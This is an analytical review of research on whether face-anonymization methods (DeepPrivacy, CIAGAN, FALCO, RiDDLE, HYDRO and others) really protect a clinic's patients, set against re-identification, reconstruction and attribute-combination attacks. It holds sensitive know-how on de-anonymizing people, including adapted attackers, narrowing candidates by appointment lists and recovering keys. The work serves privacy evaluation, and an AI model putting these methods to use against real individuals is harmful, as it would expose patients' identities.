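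FaceNet sometimes re-identifies more anonymized faces than other recognition models do. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) used six recognition models to test FIVA, a system that replaces faces in video. At a false accept rate of 0.1 percent, the match rate was zero for ArcFace, AdaFace and ElasticFace, 0.01 percent for CosFace, 0.18 percent for MagFace and 0.84 percent for FaceNet. FIVA itself uses ArcFace to choose the new identity, so the zero match rate with ArcFace mainly confirms that FIVA works as designed. Barattin and colleagues avoided this problem by optimizing with ArcFace and testing with FaceNet.

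*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found much larger failures. It tested 12 methods on 99,928 images of 2,069 people, using the face recognizers ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. At a false accept rate of 0.1 percent, only three methods prevented most faces from being matched to their originals, with success rates of 93 to 96 percent. Seven others succeeded for at most 27 percent of faces, and two for none. Wei and colleagues conclude that much of the privacy reported in earlier papers reflects tests against "a single, often outdated recognizer".

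Most of these 12 methods add noise or make-up to the real face, so the totals are weaker evidence about face replacement than they seem. The 12 did not include FALCO, but they did include CIAGAN, which was one of the successful three, although a failure rate of 4 to 7 percent is still at least 40 times the rate expected by chance. G²Face was in the middle group, so the software still matched at least 73 percent of its faces. That is hard to reconcile with the 1 percent or less in the LFW test, which also used ArcFace and AdaFace. Wei and colleagues compared each face with its own original, which makes matching easier, but Celona and colleagues did the same and found an average similarity of only 0.14 to 0.19 for G²Face. The two teams probably ran the system differently. Neither figure is a safe basis for a decision until someone explains the gap.

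### Attackers who know the anonymizer

In all the tests so far, the attacker is naive and runs ordinary recognition software on the anonymized images. An adapted attacker first trains on examples of the anonymizer's output. Researchers also call this parrot recognition, a name that goes back to work by Newton, Sweeney and Malin in 2003 and 2005. *Concealing the identity of faces in oblique images* (Sarwar, Rinner and Cavallaro, 2018) describes a naive attacker who compares a protected photo with unprotected gallery photos, and a parrot attacker who learns which filter was used and applies it to the gallery too.

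This takes little effort when the software is public, as FALCO's is. An attacker could run it on thousands of labelled celebrity portraits and train a recognition model to find what each person's anonymized portraits still have in common. The attacker could then anonymize the profile pictures of suspected patients and compare the results with the waiting-room photo.

Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, explain with a simple example why the naive attacker is a poor guide to risk. Imagine an anonymizer that cuts every face into blocks and always rearranges them in the same order. Ordinary recognition software would fail completely, and the re-identification rate would be close to zero. Yet the image has lost nothing, and anyone who worked out the order could put the face back together. In general, if r(A) is the success rate of attacker A, the risk to the patient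 is at least

max r(A) ≥ r(naive),

where the maximum runs over all the attackers she might face. A high naive rate proves that an anonymizer is unsafe. A low one only sets a lower bound on the risk.

Hanisch and colleagues tested recognition software on photos of 1,000 people from CelebA, with 8 to 20 photos per person, all cropped to the face. They anonymized the photos with ten methods, including blurring, a black bar over the eyes, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. Three quarters of each person's photos served as the gallery and the rest as the test set. The software matched each test photo to one of the 1,000 people, so random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The researchers used several off-the-shelf recognition models, as well as versions of ArcFace they had trained on anonymized photos of another 9,000 people.

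The off-the-shelf models had re-identification rates below 30 percent for every method except Fawkes, a cloaking tool, even though their gallery photos had gone through the same anonymizer. The retrained ArcFace exceeded 60 percent for blurring, Fawkes and a method that replaces random pixels. Its rate was below 30 percent for only three of the ten methods. DeepPrivacy was not one of them, so the retrained model's rate on DeepPrivacy images was between 30 and 60 percent, or at least 300 times chance.

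DeepPrivacy's generator never receives the original face, so the retrained model must have recognized people from the landmarks or from the pixels around the face, such as hair, neck and a strip of background. The result is compatible with DeepPrivacy's claim that it removes the original face, but it counts against premise 2. A naive test would have largely missed this result. Photos of one celebrity may also come from the same event, which would make the surrounding pixels more revealing than in everyday photos.

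CIAGAN was an exception, in that the naive attacker did better against it than the adapted one. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that its replacement faces made it harder for ArcFace to learn useful features during training. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that one way of training the attacker failed.

A newer system also withstood an adapted attacker. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) trained a model on pairs of anonymized and original images to restore the original faces. On CelebA-HQ, at a false match rate of 0.1 percent, the attack failed for 97 to 99 percent of faces, depending on which of four recognition models was used. But an attacker can also skip restoration and train a recognition model directly on anonymized images. *SEBA* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) tested both approaches on blurring, eye masking and DeepPrivacy, and found that training directly on anonymized images gave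 more accurate recognition than trying to restore the faces first.

Few evaluations include an attacker adapted to the anonymization. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on anonymizing biometric data, most of them about voices, faces or gait. Only eight used recognition software trained on anonymized data, and 12 used more than one recognition system.

### How the choice of people changes the result

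Hanisch and colleagues argue that researchers test anonymizers on datasets taken from face recognition, where a good test is hard for the software because it includes many people, some of whom look alike. These datasets are easy for an anonymizer, because in a crowd of thousands almost everyone has a near-double, and a small change to a face is enough to cause a misidentification. A fair test of an anonymizer would use a few people who look nothing like each other.

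Small groups are also realistic, because an attacker rarely has only a face to work from. The file name, the date or the visible equipment may already narrow the candidates for the waiting-room photo to the patients of one clinic on one afternoon.

The researchers repeated their test with 500 people, then 250, and so on down to three, drawing ten random groups of each size. As the groups became smaller, accuracy rose and the results varied more between draws. For most methods, the rise was larger than the better odds of guessing correctly could explain. When a paper uses a small test set, its re-identification rate may depend on which people were in it.

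They then chose the groups deliberately. One strategy kept the people whom ArcFace identified most reliably after anonymization. Another kept those whose anonymized faces were furthest apart in ArcFace's embedding. For groups of 15 to 500 people, both strategies raised average accuracy by more than 10 percent over the best of the ten random draws. The most resistant method tested replaces each face with an average of ten faces. With groups of three people, accuracy against this method rose from about 60 percent to about 90 percent, where guessing gives 33 percent.

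Selecting the people whom the software already identifies well inevitably produces high re-identification rates, and some of the increase may be due to chance and would not recur with new photos. These rates therefore estimate the risk to the people an anonymizer protects least, not the risk to a typical patient.

Todt and colleagues built this approach into a public testing tool and tried it on 100 easily distinguished people from CelebA, where random guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. The strongest settings of blurring and eye masking reduced recognition to below 40 percent, and in some cases below 30. DeepPrivacy's recognition rate was higher, but its images were far more useful, because a face detector's confidence was as high on them as on real photos.

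### Whom the average hides

Many papers summarize privacy as an average over all images. Le and Carlsson (2022), in *StyleID*, define it as the mean distance between the embeddings of each original face and its replacement:

I = (1/N) · Σ Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the distance for image i and N the number of images. They also give a stricter criterion, which an anonymizer meets only if Δᵢ exceeds a threshold Γ for every single image.

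The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the clinic anonymizes photos of 300 patients and requires a distance of at least 1.0. If 297 photos reach 1.3 and three reach only 0.4, the average is 1.29, well above the requirement. Recognition software could still identify those three patients, and the average would be almost the same if their faces had not been changed at all.

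Celona and colleagues' results give an idea of how common such cases are. Using the VGGFace2 version of FaceNet, they found that DeepPrivacy's faces had an average similarity of 0.19 to the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the values follow a bell curve, about one image in twenty has a similarity above 0.48, the average for FALCO. The people in those images get much less protection than the headline figure suggests.

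Breaking results down by group helps only a little. Wei and colleagues compared groups using a combined score for privacy, usefulness and image quality that runs from 0 to 1. No method's score differed by more than 0.035 between women and men or by more than 0.064 across seven ethnic groups. But protection can still vary widely within groups that have equal averages. The people at greatest risk are probably those who look unlike everyone else, and they are scattered across all the groups.

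### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test of the clinic's anonymizer would need three comparison sets. Unaltered photos would show how well the recognition software works on faces that haven't been anonymized, and random faces would show how many matches occur by coincidence. The third set would contain images that the anonymizer had changed only slightly. If the software failed to match those, a low re-identification rate for the finished images would be weak evidence that the anonymizer works. FALCO at m = 0.9 could have provided this third set if the similarity scores had confirmed that its faces closely resembled the originals.

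The testers would set their thresholds on photos cropped and aligned in the same way as the anonymized ones. They would use other photos of the same patients as the gallery, because an attacker is likely to have those. They would run several recognition models that the anonymizer had not used to choose its new faces, and they would retrain each one on the anonymizer's output. They would also try to restore the original faces.

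They would then repeat the search with galleries as small as one day's appointments, filled with the patients who are easiest to tell apart. They would report the number of images behind each percentage, and the outcome for the worst-protected patient as well as the average. If a method stayed close to chance throughout, that would support premise 1 much better than any rate in FALCO's table can.

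## Whether the original face can be reconstructed

An attacker who cannot match a replaced face may try to reconstruct the original face and search the gallery with it. If this works on the clinic's waiting-room photo, premise 1 is false, because the picture still contained the information that identifies the patient's face, even if ordinary recognition software could not detect it.

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a program to reverse an anonymized image. Inversion undoes the operation itself, for example by putting shuffled blocks back in order. Reconstruction fills in missing parts from knowledge of what faces usually look like, such as inferring the colour of a hidden eye from the visible one. Inversion can be exact, but reconstruction always leaves some difference from the original. A network that learns to reverse an anonymizer will use both where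 possible.

### Fifteen methods under the same attack

Todt and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know how the anonymizer works but can run public photos through it to get pairs of original and anonymized faces. The attacker trains a network on these pairs to reconstruct the original face from the anonymized one, then applies it to anonymized photos of other people.

The network had to handle any kind of anonymization. Most of its layers process only small neighbourhoods of pixels, which is enough for an operation like blurring. One linear layer in the middle lets every part of the output depend on every part of the input, so the network can also move pixels across the whole image. Pix2Pix, a general image-to-image network that lacks such a layer, could not put shuffled blocks back in order.

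Using photos from CelebA, the researchers trained the attacker's network on 4,500 celebrities and tested it on 300 others. They then used four recognition models to match the restored faces against a gallery of real photos of those 300 people. Random guessing would be right 0.33 percent of the time.

| What the method does to the face | Methods | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranges it | Block permutation, pixel relocation | Nearly as recognizable as the originals |
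| Obscures or perturbs it | Blurring, pixelation, eye bar, random noise, Fawkes, k-RTIO, DP Pix, DP Snow, DP Samp | Partly reversible, from very slightly to almost completely |
| Averages it with similar faces | k-Same-Pixel, k-Same-Eigen | Accuracy of 15% or less |
| Replaces it | DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | Accuracy of 15% or less |

The attack therefore at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 methods. It still worked well against most of the methods when Todt and colleagues trained the network on computer-generated faces instead of photos of real people and tested it on CelebA. But the training examples had to come from the anonymizer being attacked. A network trained on one strength of blurring did worse on another, and the larger the difference in strength, the worse it did.

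In a survey, 450 people rated how natural the anonymized faces looked. Fawkes, the cloaking tool, scored highest but was highly reversible. DeepPrivacy was the only method that combined above-average naturalness with low reversibility, although the two averaging methods came close.

### Why overwriting a face protects it better than blurring

In the general recipe for hiding a face, X′ = X ⊙ (1 − M) + Y ⊙ M, reversibility depends on how the anonymizer computes the covering material Y. For blurring,

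Y = k ∗ X,

where ∗ averages neighbouring pixels with fixed weights k. Different faces usually leave different blurs, so a network can learn which sharp face is likely to lie behind each one. DeepPrivacy computes

Y = G(X ⊙ (1 − M), p, z),

where G is the generator, p the seven landmarks and z a set of random numbers. The pixels of the patient's face do not appear on the right-hand side. If two patients had the same landmarks, hair and surroundings, DeepPrivacy would draw their new faces from the same range of possibilities, and no attacker could tell from the new face which patient it had replaced.

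An attacker can then only guess at a face that fits the hair and pose. Todt and colleagues found that against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN, k-Same-Eigen and the eye bar, recognition worked better when they skipped the restoration and ran the gallery photos through the same anonymizer. Even a naive attacker did nearly as well as one using the restoring network.

The data processing inequality implies that restoration cannot add information about who the patient is. It can only make the existing information easier for recognition software to use. This helps with a blurred face because ordinary software is trained on sharp ones. With a replaced face, the restoration network generates a nose and eyes, and the software uses these made-up features to identify the patient. An attacker can adapt the software to ignore the new face and rely on the hair or the outline of the head, as the retrained software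 of Hanisch and colleagues apparently did.

Accuracy for these four methods was at most 15 percent, but that is about 45 times what guessing would achieve. The attacker's network was deliberately simple. Its training rewarded similarity in image structure, and Todt and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity in identity might have suited the purpose better.

### A stronger attack on slightly altered faces

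In 2026, Kashyap and Ali, in *GAN-Invert*, made this improvement. Their attacker is a GAN whose generator turns a protected face into a restored one. Its training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

L = 0.3 · L_pixel + 0.2 · L_feat + 0.4 · L_attr + 0.1 · L_adv.

Training uses four losses. The first compares the pixels of the reconstructed face with those of the original, the second compares the ArcFace embeddings of the two faces, and the third compares estimates of traits such as age and expression. The fourth is the usual GAN loss, which rewards realistic faces.

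Kashyap and Ali attacked ten methods on CelebA-HQ, with no person in both the training and the test images. ArcFace then had to match each restored face to a different photo of the same person in a gallery of 1,000 people. The distance in this table is the cosine distance between the ArcFace embeddings of the original and protected faces, where 0 means identical and 1 unrelated:

| Method | Distance from original | Recognized before attack | Recognized after attack |
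|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN (synthetic make-up) | 0.23 | 22.4% | 89.6% |
| Diff-Privacy (diffusion) | 0.26 | 20.1% | 82.2% |
| Feature Subtraction | 0.26 | 20.8% | 91.2% |
| PRO-Face C | 0.30 | 22.3% | 94.5% |
| Identity Transformers (key) | 0.32 | 20.4% | 91.9% |
| VisualMixer (pixel shuffling) | 0.35 | 16.5% | 93.8% |
| AVIH (pixel perturbation) | 0.36 | 17.8% | 94.4% |
| CLIP2Protect (synthetic make-up) | 0.39 | 19.5% | 78.4% |
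| RiDDLE (key) | 0.41 | 18.8% | 80.0% |
| iFADIT (key) | 0.48 | 18.1% | 74.9% |

The average rose from 19.5 to 87.1 percent. Kashyap and Ali also retrained the network from *Fantômas* on the same data, but that network reached only about 10 percent. Someone who tested these ten methods with the older attack would have concluded they were irreversible.

We can conclude less about face replacement from this result than the table suggests, because the attack reversed much weaker versions of RiDDLE and iFADIT than a clinic would get by downloading them. Kashyap and Ali adjusted every method until software could still estimate age, gender, race and emotion from the protected faces with about 89 percent accuracy, which left the faces close to the originals. RiDDLE's distance of 0.41 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.04 when *Secure and reversible face anonymization with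 diffusion models* ran RiDDLE with its published settings. For iFADIT, the similarities were 0.52 and 0.12.

DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN were not among the ten. In a second comparison, on the methods from *Fantômas*, Kashyap and Ali report that their attack averaged 93.6 percent and the older one 88.3 percent. These can hardly be averages over all 15 methods, because if the older attack scores at most 15 percent on four of them, its average cannot exceed about 77 percent even with perfect scores on the rest. The comparison has no separate figures for DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, so it is not evidence that anyone has reversed them.

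Kashyap and Ali also offer a theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. Under the theorem, a neural network can reverse any method that changes images only within a fixed limit, with arbitrarily small error. The proof assumes that similar originals have similar protected versions. Reversal needs the converse, that similar protected versions come from similar originals, and this can fail. An anonymizer could give two lookalikes the same face while staying within the limit for both, and no network could then tell which of them was in the photo.

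The results suggest a practical limit to reconstruction. The three methods with the greatest distances had the three lowest recognition rates after the attack, and Kashyap and Ali report that restoration becomes unstable beyond a distance of about 0.6. Face replacement aims for a distance near 1, so it should resist reconstruction.

### Replacement systems that work from the original face

Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, found that a large distance is not enough. They studied systems that receive the whole face and transform it into another, which they call target-oriented. For each system they trained a separate network to restore the originals, again from pairs of images. They tested the networks on frames from FaceForensics++, a collection of face videos, and averaged the results of five recognition models:

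| System | Designed to be reversible? | Matches at a false accept rate of 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity Transformers | Yes, with a key | 100% | 97% |
| G²Face | Yes, without a key | 100% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | No | 99% | 87% |
| SimSwap | No | 97% | 79% |
| FIVA | No | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | Yes, with a key | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO, first stage only | No | 97% | 77% |
| HYDRO, complete | No | 8% | 2% |

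The FIVA results show most clearly that tests can understate the risk of re-identification if they don't try to restore the original faces. Ordinary recognition software matched fewer than 1 percent of FIVA's anonymized faces before restoration and an average of 94 percent afterward. FaceDancer and SimSwap are less typical of what a clinic would use, because they are face-swapping programs that Rosberg and colleagues adapted for anonymization by adding a component from FIVA.

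The training of HYDRO's own first stage shows how a face can look like a stranger's and still contain the original. One loss is

L_id = 1 + cos(I(x), I(x*)),

where x is the real face, x* the new one and I a version of ArcFace. It is smallest when the similarity is −1, which is a distance of 2 and far beyond the supposed limit of 0.6. Other losses reward the network for keeping pixels, expression, pose and gaze close to the original. The network can satisfy both demands by changing what ArcFace responds to and leaving faint traces of everything else. Neither a person nor ordinary recognition software notices these traces, but a network that has seen enough pairs can learn to read them.

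HYDRO's second stage is meant to destroy them. It adds random noise to the new face x₀,

x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε,

where ε is the noise and σ_t its strength. A diffusion model then removes the noise in a single step and fills in plausible detail. Rosberg and colleagues tested the parts separately. Weak noise alone reduced the matches from 97 to 4 percent but ruined the pictures. Adding the diffusion model repaired the pictures and brought the matches back up to 14 percent, so the repair also made some of the identity readable again. Stronger noise then reduced the figure to 8 percent. The paper's headline measures of image quality come from a slightly weaker setting, at which the attack matched 10 percent.

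This is good evidence that noise removes most of the traces, since the attacker had trained on the finished images. But 8 percent is 80 times the rate expected by chance. An attacker needs only a face similar enough to match, not the exact first-stage image, which Rosberg and colleagues argue nobody can recover without knowing the noise. They developed both HYDRO and the attack on it, and an outside team might find a better attack.

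The failure of a restoring network does not prove that the identity is gone, because a different kind of attack can still recover it. DecoyFace, a system that lets a server verify users without seeing their faces, hides each face behind another person's, and a restoring network recovers only this decoy. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead trained a recognition model to recover the original face's embedding and used a generator to draw a face from it. Across DecoyFace and two similar systems, the commercial service Face++ accepted between 81 and 99 percent of the resulting faces as the original person. These figures don't carry over to face replacement, because DecoyFace has to preserve identity to verify users.

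Rosberg and colleagues did not run attacks on DeepPrivacy or CIAGAN. They say that systems that erase the face first give strong protection but lose expression and gaze. This is a problem for the clinic because the systems that best preserve a strained expression process the original face, and every such system in the table was reversible until its developers added noise.

FALCO also starts from the original face, but no published study has tested whether it can be reversed. RiDDLE is the most similar method in the table. Both pass the face through a StyleGAN2 latent code, which discards much of the fine detail in a photo, and this may be why RiDDLE resisted reversal better than the others. Its reversal rate was still 47 percent, which is too high to suggest that FALCO is safe.

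### A test by NullFace's developers

NullFace raises the same concern because it reuses noise recorded from the original photo. The paper partly addresses that concern. NullFace steers the new face with a sign-reversed embedding, so an obvious attack is to reverse the signs of the anonymized face's embedding and run the process again to try to recover the original.

Kung and colleagues tried this attack on images in which NullFace had changed the whole face. The re-identification rate more than tripled but stayed very low, rising from 0.08 to 0.31 percent on CelebA-HQ and from 0.11 to 0.35 percent on FFHQ. They explain that the result also depends on the guidance scale λ and the empty embedding, neither of which an attacker would have.

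This explanation is weaker than the result, because the paper gives the scale used in its main comparison and the code is public. Guo and colleagues base their tests on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is known. NullFace has no key, so by this standard it should remain secure even against an attacker who knows everything about how it works. Kung and colleagues' test rules out one simple method of reconstruction, but they did not test the more serious attack of training a network on pairs of original and anonymized images, which succeeded against FIVA.

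### Systems that restore the face with a key

Some developers want the original face to be recoverable. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* gives the examples of videos of testimony and criminal investigations that use surveillance footage. The usual solution is a secret key, which works like a password. Anyone may see the anonymized face, but only someone with the key should be able to restore the original.

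The system that this paper proposes is the simplest to explain. It works out the noise z from which a diffusion model would generate the patient's photo. The key determines a list r of plus and minus ones, and the system multiplies the two lists number by number within the face region:

z_ano = r ⊙ z.

Flipping the signs of random noise gives equally valid random noise, so the diffusion model turns z_ano into a realistic face of someone else. To recover the patient's face, the key holder works out the noise behind the anonymized face and multiplies it by r again. Since every entry of r ⊙ r is 1, this gives back the original noise z. A wrong key flips the wrong signs and produces another stranger's face or a badly damaged image.

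Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *iFADIT*, apply the key to the face embedding. They split it into halves, z₁ and z₂, and compute

z₂′ = z₂ · exp(a) + b,

where networks calculate a and b from z₁ and the key. The owner of the key can calculate the same a and b and recover z₂ = (z₂′ − b) · exp(−a). The next step changes z₁ in the same way, with the help of z₂′, and the system repeats both steps several times. RiDDLE also uses a key, which it combines with the StyleGAN2 latent code. G²Face hides the original face inside the anonymized picture and requires no key at all.

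*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* compared the four systems on LFW. These are the true accept rates for restored faces, at a false accept rate of 0.1 percent:

| System | FaceNet | ArcFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G²Face | 24.8% | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| The paper's own system | 38.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| RiDDLE, with a stored latent code | 21.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| RiDDLE, with the key only | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
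| iFADIT | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The test also included random keys and keys with a single wrong bit. Neither kind recovered the face in any system except G²Face, which restores it for anyone who has the software.

iFADIT's developers report much better recovery. Yuan and colleagues measured an ArcFace similarity of 0.85 between restored and original faces, but the other team measured 0.12 on CelebA-HQ. That is almost exactly the similarity the faces had before restoration, as if the key had done nothing. The other team may have run the software incorrectly. Another possibility is that iFADIT has trouble with real photographs, because Yuan and colleagues trained it on faces that StyleGAN had generated.

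In wrong-key tests, the attacker uses the system's own restoration procedure. Two teams instead trained their own networks to recover faces from Identity Transformers and RiDDLE without that procedure or the owner's key. Kashyap and Ali recovered 92 percent of the faces from Identity Transformers and 80 percent of those from RiDDLE. Rosberg and colleagues, using a different test, recovered 100 percent and 47 percent. In the table above, the rightful owner recovered less than 47 percent from RiDDLE even with the key. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that RiDDLE's images contain far more of the original face than its own procedure recovers. Neither team attacked the new diffusion system in this way.

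Encryption is normally secure because the encrypted file looks like random noise to anyone without the key. A reversible anonymizer has to produce a realistic face with the right pose and expression, so its output cannot be random in this sense. And if the key is to restore the face X from the image X′, the two together must determine it:

H(X | X′, K) ≈ 0,

where K is the key and H the uncertainty that remains about X. Such a system locks the identity away and does not remove it. For these images, premise 1 is false by design.

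Protection therefore lasts only as long as the key remains secret. The diffusion system's 128-bit key has too many possible values to try them all, but an employee could leak it or an intruder steal it. Using one key for many photos adds another risk in that system. If one original became public alongside its anonymized version, someone could compare the noise behind the two and recover much of the sign pattern r, which would help to restore the other faces.

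Once other developers have downloaded the clinic's collection, the clinic cannot change the key for their copies, and anyone who obtains it, even years later, can restore the patients' faces. Destroying the key would prevent this, but it would not stop a network that can restore faces without one. The clinic does not need the original faces to train its model, so a reversible system would expose its patients to this risk for no benefit.

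## How retained facial attributes can identify a person

Hanisch and colleagues point out that several retained attributes, such as the waiting-room patient's age, expression and pose, can together be enough to identify a person. Premise 2, that such attributes do not identify anyone, is nearly always true of a single attribute but can be false of a combination.

### Identification as narrowing down

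Every trait that an attacker learns about a person rules out the people who lack it. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, and one bit halves the number of candidates. If a share p of people have a trait, learning it provides

b = log₂(1/p)

bits. To single out one person among N, an attacker needs log₂ N bits. That is about 33 bits for the population of the Earth, but only 11.7 for a gallery of 3,421 people. If the attacker knows that the patient was one of 20 people with appointments that afternoon, 4.3 bits are enough.

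Details that look harmless can provide many bits of identifying information. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the line of text a browser sends to websites to identify its software carries about 10.5 bits on average, so only one in 1,500 other users would share it. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87 percent of Americans.

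Adding up the bits of several traits gives the right total only if the traits are independent. Otherwise, each new trait counts only as far as it narrows down the people who remain:

b(A and B) = log₂(1/P(A)) + log₂(1/P(B | A)),

where P(B | A) is the share of people with trait A who also have trait B. Grey hair rules out most people in a crowd, but far fewer in a group of sixty-year-olds. The following table applies this to the patient, with invented frequencies:

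| Trait | Share of all people | Bits on its own | Share of those still in question | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Grey hair | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Glasses | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Arched eyebrows | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Pointed nose | 1 in 4 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The correct total is 9 bits, not 13, so the description would fit about seven other people in a gallery of 3,421. With 13 bits, it would usually fit nobody else in the gallery. About 16 million people on Earth would fit the 9-bit description, but among 20 patients seen in one afternoon, the chance that it fits anyone else is about 4 percent.

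### What labels alone reveal

The table assumes that the attacker reads every trait correctly, and mistakes quickly reduce the information. For *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people check a sample of CelebA's attribute labels, and the checkers agreed with 85 percent of them. A label that applies to half of all people is worth one bit if it is always right. If it is wrong 15 percent of the time, it is worth only

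1 − h(0.15) = 0.39 bits,

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty that an error rate of e introduces. Labels for the shape of the face can be worse. For "oval face", agreement was 62 percent, and guessing would have achieved 50.

Terhörst and colleagues also tested whether labels alone can identify people. They used 47 yes-or-no labels on photos of more than 9,000 people. They trained a simple statistical model on a fifth of these people to weight each label, then used it to match photos of the rest. The model had some success, but they accept that its accuracy may be too low for some applications. Gender was the most informative label. Hair and beards also mattered, as did more permanent features such as bushy eyebrows and a pointed nose. Glasses in both photos were strong evidence for a match, but their absence from both was weak evidence. This follows from the formula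 for bits, because only a minority of people wear glasses.

*Facial Soft Biometrics for Recognition in the Wild* (2022) lists earlier tests of the same idea. In a 2016 test, software compared 152 people by 40 yes-or-no attributes and had an equal error rate of 17 percent, meaning that it missed 17 percent of true matches and accepted 17 percent of strangers at the same setting. At that setting, a search through all 152 people would return about 26 wrong candidates. In 2019, *Some Research Problems in Biometrics* still listed the upper limit on the uniqueness of such traits as an open problem.

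### An attack on redrawn people

Many anonymizers keep much more than labels. Kupyn and Rupprecht (2024), in *Dataset Enhancement with Instance-Level Augmentations*, use a diffusion model to redraw the whole person, including hair and clothes. They give the generator three maps of the original photo so that existing annotations, such as an outline traced around the original person, also fit the new one. A mask marks the person's silhouette, an edge map traces contours like a line drawing, and a depth map estimates how far each point is from the camera.

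Redrawn images remained useful for training when Kupyn and Rupprecht replaced every person in COCO. An object detector trained on the new images scored 38.3 out of 100, compared with 39.3 for one trained on the originals. To test privacy, they used ArcFace to compare each face with its redrawn version. It matched 373 of 262,465 faces, or 0.14 percent, and almost all of these looked like false matches on inspection. That is plausible, since a typical false accept rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 262 matches by chance. But ArcFace had not been trained on redrawn faces, so this was a test against a naive attacker.

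Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation*, tried an adapted attacker. They redrew the people in CelebA's portraits, trained a network on 3,654 celebrities and tested it on 3,421 others. Each training pair consisted of a real photo and the redrawn version of a different photo of the same person. The network therefore had to learn what stays the same about a person from one photo to the next. For person k, with embeddings z_k for the real photo and ẑ_k for the redrawn one, training minimizes

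L = −log [ exp(s(z_k, ẑ_k)/τ) / Σ_{j≠k} ( exp(s(z_k, z_j)/τ) + exp(s(z_k, ẑ_j)/τ) ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum covers the other people in the same training batch. The loss falls when the two embeddings of person k become more similar, or when z_k becomes less similar to the embeddings of everyone else. The constant τ, usually 0.05, determines how much the closest lookalikes count.

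In the test, the network searched a gallery of real photos for the person in each redrawn image. The gallery never contained the photo from which the redrawn image came. The table shows how often the right person ranked first, for an older standard network (ResNet50) and a newer one (ConvNeXt):

| Reference photos per person | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| All available, about 14 on average | 68.1% | 69.7% |
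| Up to five | 64.5% | – |
| One | 23.9% | 26.3% |

A random guess would be right 0.03 percent of the time. With only one reference photo per person, ResNet50 was right about 800 times as often, and with five it did almost as well as with the full collection. The attacker also did not need redrawn images of the target, since training on such images in a separate test did not increase the share of people ranked first.

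The lower ranks also matter, because an attacker may be able to narrow down the candidates in other ways. With one reference photo, ResNet50 placed the right person among the first 10 for 41.4 percent of images and among the first 100 for 68.5 percent. Suppose the gallery shrinks to the right person and 19 others drawn at random. Someone in 100th place has 99 people ahead of them, and the chance that none of these is among the 19 is about

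(1 − 99/3,420)¹⁹ ≈ 0.57.

The chance is higher for anyone who ranked better. Together with the shares above, these chances imply that the right person would come first for at least 56 percent of images, compared with 5 percent by guessing. If the clinic's patients were as easy to distinguish as these celebrities, an attacker with the afternoon's appointment list and one photo of each patient would usually identify the right patient.

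### Which details identify people

Lorenz and colleagues suspected that the preserved edges were responsible. To test this, they redrew a smaller collection in four ways, trained a network on each version and searched a gallery of about 100 people, where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time:

| What the generator receives | One reference photo | All reference photos |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, edges and depth | 22.4% | 72.1% |
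| Silhouette and depth | 18.1% | 65.8% |
| Silhouette and edges | 17.9% | 64.0% |
| Silhouette only | 3.2% | 21.7% |

These networks were trained on far fewer people than the networks in the main test, which probably explains why they did no better even though their gallery was much smaller.

Removing one of the two maps made little difference, but removing both eliminated most of the matches. This seems to be because a depth map of a face already contains many of its edges, since the nose, eye sockets and jaw all appear as changes in depth. Lorenz and colleagues measured how similar the edges of the original and redrawn images were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 0.62 with both maps, 0.59 with depth alone and 0.61 with edges alone, but 0.51 with neither. A developer who removed only the edge map would therefore gain little privacy.

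The redrawn face can have different skin and eyes, but its nose and mouth keep roughly the same shape and spacing as in the original. These features differ between people and change little between photos of the same person, so premise 2 does not hold for them.

In another experiment, the network received only edge drawings. When it trained on drawings made from redrawn images, it ranked the right person in its top ten for 27.2 percent of images, with one reference photo each. With the full pictures, the figure was just over 40 percent, so the lines alone preserve much of what the network uses.

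Lorenz and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has no access to the anonymizer and trains on edge drawings of ordinary photos. This attacker ranked the right person in the top ten for 4.6 percent of images with one reference photo, and for 4.9 percent with all the reference photos. The introduction to an early draft of the paper gives a success rate of 25.1 percent, but the draft's results table shows 4.9. The published paper compares the 4.9 percent with a chance rate of 0.03 percent, but that is the chance of ranking the right person first. The chance of ranking them in the top ten is about 0.3 percent, so the attack is roughly 16 times better than guessing. This is a real leak, but with one reference photo, an attacker with access to the anonymizer succeeded about six times as often.

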